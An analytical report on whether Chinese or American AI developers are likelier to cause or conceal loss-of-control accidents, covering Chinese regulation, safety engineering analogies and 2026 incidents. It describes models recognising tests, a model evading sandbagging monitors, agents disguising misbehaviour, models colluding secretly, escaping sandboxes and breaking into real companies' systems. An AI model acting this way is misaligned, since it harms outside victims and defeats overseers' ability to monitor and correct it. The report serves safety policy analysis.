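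Chinese models present the same difficulty. On October 26, 2026, Fangcun, a Chinese company that tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. 新智元 reports that the model showed awareness of being tested in 77 to 95 percent of cases when the tests had an obvious safety conflict, and in 25 to 67 percent when Fangcun presented the tasks as ordinary engineering or research. Fangcun's own unpublished tests also aroused less suspicion than widely used public tests, which may have leaked into the training data. Apollo and Fangcun used different tests, so these figures don't show that DeepSeek's model is more suspicious than OpenAI's. Like the China Media Project, Fangcun needed no special access.

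Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its assessment, because it may be more common than the company believes. The report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models acting against their operators' intentions as "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards.

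They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

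So one of the developers that publish most about their own failures does not know how likely it is to notice them, and there is little basis for claiming to know this about a Chinese developer. From what outsiders can see, developers in the two countries differ more in how much they disclose than in how often they notice failures. But Chinese developers disclose so little that a large difference in noticing could also be hidden.

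### Safety engineering without failure rates

When reactor engineers model rare accidents, they list the events that could start one, then follow each through the safeguards that would have to fail. Take a plant that loses its grid connection once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and in one case in ten the staff cannot restore power before the fuel overheats. If the failures are independent, the chance of damage in a given year is

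1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500,000

This estimate depends on its assumptions. If a tenth of generator failures have a cause that disables both machines, such as a flood, the accident becomes nearly six times as likely. At Fukushima, the tsunami knocked out almost all the generators at once. But engineers can at least debate the right number, because they have decades of experience with thousands of generators and can calculate how fast fuel heats up without cooling.

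One could try a similar calculation for AI by multiplying the chance that a model attempts something harmful, the chance that a monitoring program misses it, and the chance that a human reviewer misses it too. OpenAI's simulation provides something like the first number. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of the 54,218 tasks, or 0.063 percent, compared with 73 for Sol. But this rate covers only coding tasks at one company, counts only the misbehaviour that the monitor recognised, and is weak evidence about the next model. Developers replace frontier models within months, too soon for a model to build up the kind of operating history that a generator has.

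The safeguards may also fail together. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both have the same weaknesses, much as one flood can disable two generators in the same basement. No established theory predicts how a model will behave in an untested situation.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is generous to call the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead.

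Much of the advantage of a good safety culture comes from knowing what to watch, so differences in safety culture between countries may matter less for AI than for physical industries. A careful reactor crew watches temperature, pressure and control rods, but an equally careful AI company may watch the wrong things and be less protected by its habits. Carefulness still helps, since a careful company will look into surprises that a careless one ignores.

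### What AI can borrow from other industries

Some safety engineering methods don't need failure rates. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends one of them, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, rail and car manufacturing. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, whereas older methods focus on broken parts. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then map who or what controls each process, identify how each control action could become unsafe, and describe what could lead to that.

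For an AI agent, one control action would be an engineer's order to shut it down. The order might never come, or might come after the agent has copied itself elsewhere. The engineer might not know anything was wrong because the monitoring program sends its alerts to another team. Even without knowing how often any of this happens, an analyst can see that the monitor should alert the engineer directly.

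Mylius found that AI companies' safety frameworks describe workshops, expert discussion and forecasting, but no systematic way to identify hazards. Checking each part of a system separately would not be enough, because an input filter and a monitoring program may each work correctly and still leave a gap between them. In a pilot of one systematic method at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Fixing those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The method applies to the whole system around a model and cannot reveal what the model is inclined to do. It also gives no probabilities, so it can make AI safer without making forecasts of AI accidents more accurate.

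Kierans and colleagues think AI companies can learn more from the nuclear industry. They compare a reactor meltdown with an AI system that escapes control, because either could do more damage than the company responsible could pay for. They want AI companies to document how they dealt with safety problems and why they accepted particular risks. They also want developers to remain responsible when others misuse their systems, just as nuclear operators are liable for harm that intruders cause if security was inadequate. They concede that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes seem less clear than those of nuclear ones. They also point out that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, when regulators cannot see them.

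Researchers in the wider literature are more doubtful about the similarities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the analogy object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the development. Experts also disagree much more about the risks of AI than about the effects of a nuclear bomb, and AI is changing quickly and unpredictably.

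Hatz still defends the analogy because many of its uses don't depend on close similarity. It gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered equally ambitious ones for nuclear technology. Even finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI can be useful.

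Most of this work is about weapons and treaties, and none of it uses the nuclear record to make a prediction. Reactor accidents could help forecast how often Chinese AI will fail only if reactors and AI were alike in the factors that determine how often accidents happen. Critics and defenders agree that AI is different or poorly understood in those respects. The nuclear record therefore supports Drexel and Kelley's advice about what to guard against better than it supports their claim about where accidents are most likely.

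### Copies, borders and adaptation

Soviet engineers could find and modify every remaining RBMK reactor after Chernobyl, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. If 10,000 people download a model with a dangerous fault and 90 percent of them later install a corrected version, a thousand faulty copies remain, and anyone who has one can make more. Accident records mostly count events that end, so they are a poor guide to how long such a fault will stay dangerous. The persistence of these faults makes forecasts based on accident counts less reliable and the outcome they forecast more serious.

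Irreversible release currently matters more for Chinese developers because they publish the weights of many of their best models. They can still take precautions beforehand, as Moonshot did when it removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while preparing to publish its weights, according to 新智元. But once the weights are published, even strict enforcement in China can do little about copies in other countries.

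Harm from AI can also cross borders much faster than radioactive fallout. Chernobyl's fallout took about two days to reach Sweden and became more dilute on the way, while an AI agent can attack a server on another continent within seconds, without weakening over distance. This speed makes an accident more serious because other governments may have no time to prepare. But harm that crosses borders also weakens the pessimistic forecast about concealment, because a foreign victim has its own logs and no reason to protect the developer. An authoritarian government could hide an AI failure inside one of its ministries far more easily than an attack on a foreign bank.

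Finally, unlike a physical hazard, a model may adapt to its tests. A coal seam gives off the same amount of gas whether or not an inspector is present, but training can reward a model for behaving well only when it detects a test. Astra has also become much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. For passages of roughly 1,000 *tokens* (the word fragments that models process), it complied 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test without revealing this, Astra could evade even monitors designed to catch deliberate underperformance. Astra was following instructions in these cases, and OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding complex reasoning inside unrelated text. But the results show that such a model could hide a good deal if training ever rewarded it for doing so.

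Allowing for unseen failures makes the forecast worse for every country, but it narrows the predicted gap between countries. If a careful developer catches 90 of every 100 dangerous faults and a careless one catches 50, they release 10 and 50 faults respectively, so the careless developer is five times as dangerous. If 30 of those 100 faults never show up in any test, and each developer catches the same share of the other 70 as before, the careful developer releases 37 faults and the careless one releases 65. Both are more dangerous than before, but the careless developer is now less than twice as dangerous as the careful one.

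## Judging whether a state's wish for control makes it cautious with AI

There is a respectable argument that authoritarian governments won't tolerate careless AI developers, though pessimists assume they will. A ruling party that allows no rivals has more to fear than most governments from an AI system it cannot control. Unlike elected politicians, who expect to lose office eventually, the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party don't plan to hand power to anyone, so they would lose far more if a system took decisions out of their hands.

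Authoritarian governments can also stop a project without first persuading a court or legislature. In 2020, Chinese regulators suspended the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute, and the government later wrecked a for-profit tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a history of Chinese AI policy, Singer and Sheehan (2025) place both actions in a period when the Communist Party put political control ahead of growth.

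But leaders need to know when to use this power. Suppose a leader stops a project whenever

chance of losing control × cost of losing control > benefit of the project

Suppose losing control would do 100 units of harm and the project would bring 3 units of benefit. If the engineers think there is a 5 percent chance of losing control, the expected harm is 5 and the leader should stop. Now suppose two layers of officials pass the estimate to the leader, and each halves it to avoid trouble. The leader hears 1.25 percent, calculates an expected harm of 1.25, and wrongly lets the project continue, despite fearing loss of control as much as the argument requires.

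Soviet history suggests that fear of losing control makes a state careful about some dangers and not others. In the early years of the Soviet arsenal, the KGB guarded many nuclear warheads separately from the units that would fire them, because a general with his own bomb could threaten the leadership. Soviet officials took less care over the control rods at Chernobyl. The same fear also led Soviet leaders to give some of their command to a machine. In the mid-1980s they brought into service Perimeter, a partly automatic system for launching missiles if an American attack had killed them.

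### What a model says, who uses it and whether it obeys

A government may want to control what a model says, who can use it, or whether it obeys its operators, and each aim leads to different safety work.

*Content control*, meaning rules on what a model may say, especially about politics, requires filters, lists of forbidden topics and people who check answers. Some of this work helps with other dangers. The training that makes a model refuse to discuss the Tiananmen massacre can also make it refuse to explain how to culture anthrax. Regulators gain experience too. Singer and Sheehan think that through China's early rules on recommendation algorithms, officials learned what information to request from AI companies and which changes they could feasibly require.

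An examiner can't tell from a model's answers about Taiwan whether an agent will work around a blocked command to finish its task. Content control could even make deception harder to detect, because it trains a model to withhold information it has from the person asking.

A government that worries about who uses a model will adopt identity checks, protection of the weights and limits on foreigners. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly had to hand in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. Such measures make theft and terrorism harder, but they don't change how the model behaves for authorised users, who usually include the state. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for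 the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A minister with that worry will want better defences, and perhaps also a Chinese model that is as good at attacking.

A state's wish for obedient AI leads it to fund work on preventing loss of control, such as tests for deception, monitoring of agents and reliable shutdown procedures. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that Chinese researchers have found agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety and disguised misbehaviour as legitimate. This should alarm a party that demands discipline from its own members. However, a perfectly obedient model would still be dangerous if it were given dangerous orders.

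### Which Chinese rules are binding

In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft of what became China's best-known AI rules. The draft covered *generative AI*, which produces text, images and other material, and would have required companies to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and output. No developer could meet this requirement. Scholars objected in articles and at roundtables, and companies, particularly Baidu, quietly lobbied for changes. The final Interim Measures, published that July, were less strict.

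The measures are binding and mainly concern content. Models must reflect "socialist core values" and must not produce anything that "subverts state power". Before offering a model to the public, a developer has to file documents with the CAC and pass a security assessment. Singer and Sheehan report that the CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The increase suggests that it had become more confident that companies could control their models' output.

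A Chinese national standard on safety requirements for generative AI services took effect in November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace models so quickly that regulators may struggle to enforce the stricter requirements.

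Loss of control appears in a different set of documents. In September 2024, standards bodies under the CAC published an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework said it could not be ruled out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, published a year later, added that a sudden "leap" in the AI's intelligence might come first.

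Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that version 2.0 recommends keeping the final decision with humans at critical stages. It also recommends that developers build "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. For open models, it recommends only a more thorough assessment of how flaws spread from a model to the products built on it.

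None of this is binding, though Chinese standards bodies can turn such guidance into rules quickly. Four months after the first framework, they had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards had taken effect by October 2025, including those on labelling AI-generated content, but Sheehan and Singer mention none on circuit breakers among them.

Emergency planning has followed the same pattern. A standards body issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies in late 2025. They set out procedures and responsibilities but mention frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China.

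Chinese institutions have paid more attention to obedience in 2026. In February, a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its benchmark for testing models, AI Safety in China reported. In May, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to the Straits Times, these require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They are the closest thing China has to a rule about obedience, but guidelines normally carry less legal force than the 2023 measures.

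Not all the recent work points this way. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes another state-led benchmark, announced in July, that addresses leaked data and false answers. The binding rules of 2026 also cover other matters. One regulates AI companions and took effect in July, and another, issued on a trial basis in April, governs ethics reviews. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* translates the draft of the April regulation, which requires companies and universities to confirm that their technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the party. A review committee could use the duty to protect lives to stop a model that evades its operators, but only if it checked for such behavior.

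In September, the standards body published version 3.0 of the framework and the CAC drew attention to loss-of-control risks, according to AI Safety in China (2026). China still has no national AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law and on safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that developers and operators will have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, while transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under supervision, will ease their burden.

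| Document | Does it address loss of control? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023, with registration and assessment | No, mainly content | Yes |
| Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Yes | No |
| Emergency-response guidelines, 2025 | Briefly | No |
| Ethics-review measures, 2026 | Only through a general duty to protect life | Yes, on trial |
| Guidelines on agents, 2026 | Yes | Weakly, if at all |
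| National AI law | Unknown | Not yet passed |

Hardly any of Beijing's provisions on loss of control are binding. A contributor to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested judging Beijing's seriousness by whether it has binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53. That test is fair, and Beijing does not yet meet it.

### Xi's speech and China's safety association

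At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, 2026). He also said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Chinese officials had used similar words before. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. But AI Safety in China had concluded from a major internet conference in late 2025 that most talk of frontier risks still came from experts rather than top leaders. Xi's speech changed that, and because officials look to the leader for their priorities, it gives people who want to work on loss of control something to cite when they ask for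 money.

Other officials can cite the same speech, because Xi also called for open-source development and wider use of AI, and opposed stretching the idea of national security too far. He didn't announce any rule for developers or say which humans should be in control, though Sheehan and Singer think the party fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control.

Some of the experts who have pressed this issue lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The association launched in February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Singer and Sheehan consider its claim of strong government support credible. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive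 people, and Yi Zeng, who said this year that scientists have no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe.

These quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, so it has a reason to collect encouraging statements. The statements are still genuine, and few American officials have gone as far. The association has no known power to enter a laboratory or delay a release. It can advise the leadership and speak for China abroad, but if the leadership ignores its advice, it has no one else to appeal to. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that the debate is quiet because it is controlled rather than because people agree.

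### Whether the rules are about safety at all

In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler (2026) calls China's rules "an instrument of political control" and thinks it is a mistake to read them as safety rules in the Western sense. He works at CNAS, the think tank that published much of the original case for pessimism. Drexel and Kelley feared that the party would handle AI incompetently, but Remler mainly fears that it will use AI competently for surveillance, censorship, espionage and war.

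The wording of the rules supports him. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of a draft standard on training data, "safety" covers both people's physical safety and the removal of criticism of party rule.

Remler's account of the binding rules is right, but it fits Framework 2.0 less well. He cites its concern about "challenges to existing social order", but Framework 2.0 also recommends circuit breakers and keeping weapons data out of training, neither of which helps much with censorship. He also says the rules are meant to keep AI systems "visible, interpretable, and subject to oversight by the state". A regulator who wants that for political reasons should still want to know whether a model hides its reasoning, so political control and work to prevent loss of control over AI can need some of the same tools.

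A more serious problem for the argument from control is that the party's leaders may not feel the fear that is supposed to make them careful. The party's adoption targets show that it is eager to spread AI throughout the country, and Remler, in passing, takes this as a sign that its apparatus of control is robust. The leaders may share that confidence, and may believe they have mastered AI because it no longer produces embarrassing statements about them.

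### Control when strong, growth when weak

Singer and Sheehan doubt that the party's attitude is constant enough for a simple forecast. In their account, China's leaders loosen the rules when they feel technologically weak and tighten them when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020 they wanted growth and regulated little. They then believed that China had largely caught up, and cracked down. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed that they had fallen behind, just as the economy was doing badly, so they softened the 2023 measures and postponed a national AI law. "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a title by one leading scholar of AI law, reflected the mood of the time.

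Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese AI has looked strong while the economy has looked weak. Singer and Sheehan say the two had always moved together before, so the pattern no longer gives a clear prediction. The promise of a national law in November 2026, softened by transition periods and sandboxes, is consistent with a government under pressure both to regulate AI and to hold back.

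A forecaster should therefore expect the party's caution to vary from year to year and to be weakest when China is behind in the AI race, which is also when its developers have the most reason to skip tests.

The swings they describe are mostly in political control, though, and concern about losing control of AI has not followed them closely, since it grew during the years when political control was looser. China took part in the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, in November 2023, and a major party meeting in July 2024 called for a system to supervise AI safety. The party's confidence probably influenced this concern less than growing AI capabilities and foreign experts did, which is mildly encouraging because neither of those depends on the Chinese economy.

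### If a Chinese laboratory builds a dangerous hacker

The newsletter ChinaTalk has tried to work out what Beijing would do with a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Mythos was so capable at cyberattacks that the White House set up what amounted to compulsory approval of frontier models. So a democratic government also sought more control over AI in response to a model it considered dangerous.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, describes three scenarios in which the Chinese company Z.ai builds such a model. In the first, the company publishes the weights as usual, and officials discover the danger after thousands of people have copies. In the second, ministries and large state companies get the model first, followed by trusted private firms and eventually everyone else. In the third, the state keeps the full model for itself, uses it to hack weaker countries, and gives the public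 a less capable version.

Three of the newsletter's staff gave odds for all the stories, averaging 52 percent for staged release, 33 percent for release as usual and 15 percent for secrecy. A fourth, Irene Zhang, thought secrecy was most likely, at 45 percent, and including her estimate raises the average for secrecy to about 22 percent. These are guesses about invented stories, but the staff follow Chinese AI for a living, and most of them expect the state to intervene.

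The officials' reasons matter more than the odds. In these stories they fear hackers or want a weapon, so they control who uses the model, but nobody asks whether it obeys. A staged release would still leave time for tests that might reveal disobedience, and the delay in that story is believable. Officials told to evaluate the model before deploying it keep evaluating because none of them wants to be blamed for what happens after its release. The fear of punishment that keeps engineers quiet about a fault can also make officials slow to approve a model.

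Part of the system needed for such a delay already exists. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this claim in its title, and the CAC's registration system is such a gate. But one of ChinaTalk's staff observed that the government did not seem to monitor new models for cyber or biological abilities, and that Moonshot had released Kimi K3 without apparent scrutiny, so officials would have to change what they check at registration. The State Council discussed testing and certification for AI on June 29, and Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) took this to mean that Beijing was preparing to control releases.

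Whoever did the checking would need both technical skill and authority over security. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) finds that neither Beijing nor Washington yet has a body with both.

### Secret projects

The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in China, not to models that a company or institute uses only internally, and the CAC's registry lists only public-facing products. An army unit or intelligence agency can therefore run a frontier model without registering it. A stolen model would almost certainly end up in an organization like these, since registering it would mean admitting the theft.

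Zhang points out that China has a long history of secret strategic projects. "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that built its nuclear weapons and first satellite, was highly classified in its early years, and some of its researchers could not speak about their work for decades. Under the "Third Front", Mao's government built industrial cities in remote regions to hide them from the Americans and Soviets. A frontier model would be easier to hide, because satellites can photograph a data centre but not the chips inside it, and a secret model could share a building with ordinary ones. Hiding the people who build it would be harder. China has few top AI researchers, they know each other, and many have lived abroad, so colleagues might notice if several disappeared into government work.

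Private companies would have trouble staying out of such a project. According to Remler, they have no legal grounds to refuse a request from the party, and it would be politically impossible for them to try.

The wish for control should be strongest in secret military work, because a disobedient weapon threatens the leadership more directly than a disobedient chatbot. A leader may also fear that an obedient weapon will help a rival faction. A state running a stolen American model has another reason for care, since the model's makers might have hidden something in it. Suspicious officials would probably keep the model on isolated computers, which is good practice whatever their motive.

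Secrecy weakens that caution by limiting who can report problems. In the earlier example, the leader heard 1.25 percent when the engineers had said 5 percent. In a public company, a journalist or an outside tester might have supplied the higher figure, but a secret programme has neither. Its leaders may also want the model to attack foreign computers, which means connecting it to the internet and ending its isolation.

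The only well-known public commitment that covers this kind of work is Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot check whether it is being kept, and it does not cover cyberattacks, drones or intelligence.

Democracies make similar exceptions. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The difference is that legislators, courts and reporters in democracies can sometimes find out what a secret programme is doing, as they have with surveillance, though often years late.

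### Russia and the Gulf monarchies

The argument that a state's wish for control makes it cautious with AI relies on features of China that many authoritarian states lack: a disciplined ruling party, capable regulators and frontier developers within their reach.

Russia shows that a ruler who wants control can still give some of it up for something useful. For years, Vladimir Putin let Yevgeny Prigozhin run Wagner, a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine, Syria and Africa. In June 2023, Wagner's troops marched towards Moscow. A ruler who accepted the risk of a mutiny to win battles might accept an unreliable AI system for the same reason, especially during a war. Russia's handling of secret weapons is also a cause for concern. In August 2019, an explosion during a weapons test near the village of Nyonoksa killed five nuclear specialists. The defence ministry first reported two deaths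 and normal radiation levels, although the nearby city of Severodvinsk recorded a brief rise.

Russian companies train their own models, but these are well behind the frontier, and anyone in Russia can download better ones from China. The Kremlin can punish the people who run such a model but can't make its foreign developer correct it.

Two Gulf monarchies, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, want AI to help their economies depend less on oil, and they buy advanced chips from American companies under export licences. Their rulers are no more tolerant of rivals than Xi is, but outside pressure is probably a better reason to expect caution from them, because a supplier can set conditions and stop deliveries. The Emirates have accepted such an arrangement before, with nuclear power. A South Korean company built their reactors at Barakah, they promised the United States not to enrich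 uranium, and a former senior American regulator was the first head of their nuclear authority.

So the wish for control may make China more cautious with AI, but not the Gulf states or Russia. For the Gulf, a forecaster should look at who supplies the technology, and for Russia, at how badly the government needs it.

### What would show caution, and what would show only censorship

Some events, such as speeches about human control or limits on foreign access to Chinese models, would be weak evidence of caution, because a state that only wanted to censor would produce them too. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported in July 2026 that regulators were considering such limits.

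Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the wish for control makes China cautious about losing control of AI and that it produces only censorship. If the leader of a cautious state has an 80 percent chance of giving another speech like Xi's, and the leader of one that only censors has a 70 percent chance, hearing the speech should raise the estimate of caution from 50 to only 53 percent. If regulators in a cautious state have a 20 percent chance of visibly delaying a popular model within a year because it deceived its testers, and those in a state that only censors have a 2 percent chance, a single case should raise the estimate from 50 to 91 percent. A year without such a case should lower it from 50 to only 45 percent, partly because regulators might delay a model quietly.

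The events below resemble the delayed model more than the speech. The disclosure duty promised in November will probably be an early test. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that leading Chinese developers had so far published results by launch for only nine of 857 releases.

| Where to look | Control is producing caution if | Control is producing only censorship if |
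|---|---|---|
| The national AI law | It makes developers test for loss of control, with penalties, before they use a model internally | It spells out forbidden content and leaves human control as a principle |
| Registration | Officials delay a model that evades shutdown or deceives testers | Officials delay models only over political answers |
| Incident reports | A company reports an escaped agent, keeps its licence, and other developers learn the details | Reports go to the CAC and nobody else hears of them, or the person who reported loses their job |
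| Secret projects | The government names a body that can inspect military and intelligence models | The rules continue to stop at public services |
| A widening American lead | Regulators keep their safety tests although companies complain | Regulators drop the tests and keep the political ones |

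## Checking the forecast against how AI has been handled so far

If Drexel and Kelley are right, the difference they predict should already show in how AI companies behave. Chinese developers would test their models less before release than American developers, disclose less when something goes wrong, and take longer to correct it. Outsiders can compare the two countries' pre-release tests, published safety frameworks, disclosed incidents, and responses to those incidents. Tests and frameworks are mostly evidence about whether developers are careless, disclosures about whether they conceal problems, and responses about whether they fail to learn from them.

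Before 2026 there were hardly any incidents to compare. Between March and September of that year, the public learned that models from six developers, four American and two Chinese, had acted outside the environments they were supposed to stay in.

### The American incidents

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems and reached internal data and credentials. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion that week but did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, both its own models, had attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability because they inferred that it might hold the answers. OpenAI says its security team also noticed the activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when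 the two companies made contact.

On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on other services. In early August, its researchers said the models had used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge, according to Fortune (2026). *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, the head of CSET, as asking for far more detail so that others could learn from the case.

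OpenAI deactivated the prototype and put stricter controls on its infrastructure, accepting that this would slow research. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour. In a later technical report, OpenAI lists further changes, including monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central process for handling incidents.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It had identified three break-ins by July 24, notified the victims on July 27, and published its account on July 30. The earliest break-ins dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to notice them and then six days to tell the public. The two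 victims it had reached had not noticed anything.

In the most serious case, a Claude model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, they did. Anthropic promised to monitor tests more closely and check contractors more strictly. At first it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but in September, after a longer analysis, it judged that the models had misbehaved.

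Meta disclosed much less. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed a break-in on August 5 and blamed a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Huo called the statement brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026). Meta told Fortune it would publish a full retrospective after its investigation.

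Google's incident happened in May but was the last to become public. During a test run by the security firm Irregular, Gemini got into the protected systems of three companies. Google confirmed this on September 18, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said that Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as belonging to real companies, that it did no damage, and that this was not a case of misalignment. Google also said it had made sure the companies knew and had changed its testing procedures with Irregular.

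But Google made this statement only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the break-ins (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). By then Google was one of the few AI companies that had not disclosed a lapse, according to Sabin (2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. That is fair only if Google had known for months, and the statement Xinhua quotes gives no date.

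Irregular was also the contractor in Anthropic's three cases. In tests at both companies, the name of an invented target matched a real internet address. Two of the four American developers therefore had accidents with a common cause, and these accidents are not independent evidence of American carelessness.

### The Chinese incidents

The two Chinese incidents look milder. In March, developers affiliated with Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and was trying to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. They described the incident in their own research paper, apparently without any victim or journalist forcing them to. AFP's *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) recounts the case but does not report what the developers changed afterwards.

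Frontier Security's finding about Moonshot's Kimi K3 became public on August 7. The test environment the model escaped came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Kimi K3 did not try to attack anyone outside. Moonshot did not immediately comment. It later removed material on cyberattacks from its next model's training, though it is unclear whether the finding was the reason.

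This case is weak evidence about Moonshot's own containment, because an American firm ran the test in a British environment. It is better evidence about the model, Kimi K3, which anyone can download. Frontier Security's chief executive complained that it had no guardrails against hacking.

| Developer | What the model did | Who found it | How it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Contacted an outside server and tried to mine cryptocurrency | Its developers | Their own paper, then news reports | Unclear |
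| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | Days |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations, with a fourth case found later | Anthropic | Anthropic on July 30 | About three months, longer for the fourth case |
| Meta | Broke into one company | Unclear | Reporters, and Meta on August 5 | Unclear |
| Moonshot | Left a test environment but attacked nobody | Frontier Security | Frontier Security, through the press | At most three weeks after the model's release |
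| Google | Broke into three companies | Unclear | The *Wall Street Journal*, then Google on September 18 | About four months |

### Who made the companies talk

Of the four American companies, only Anthropic published before outsiders knew, and it investigated only because of OpenAI. OpenAI spoke publicly after its victim had. Reporters revealed the Google case and at least part of the Meta case. American openness in 2026 therefore owed at least as much to victims, journalists and competitors as to the companies' own candour. This doesn't reflect well on American developers, but it supports Drexel and Kelley's premise that outside checks matter.

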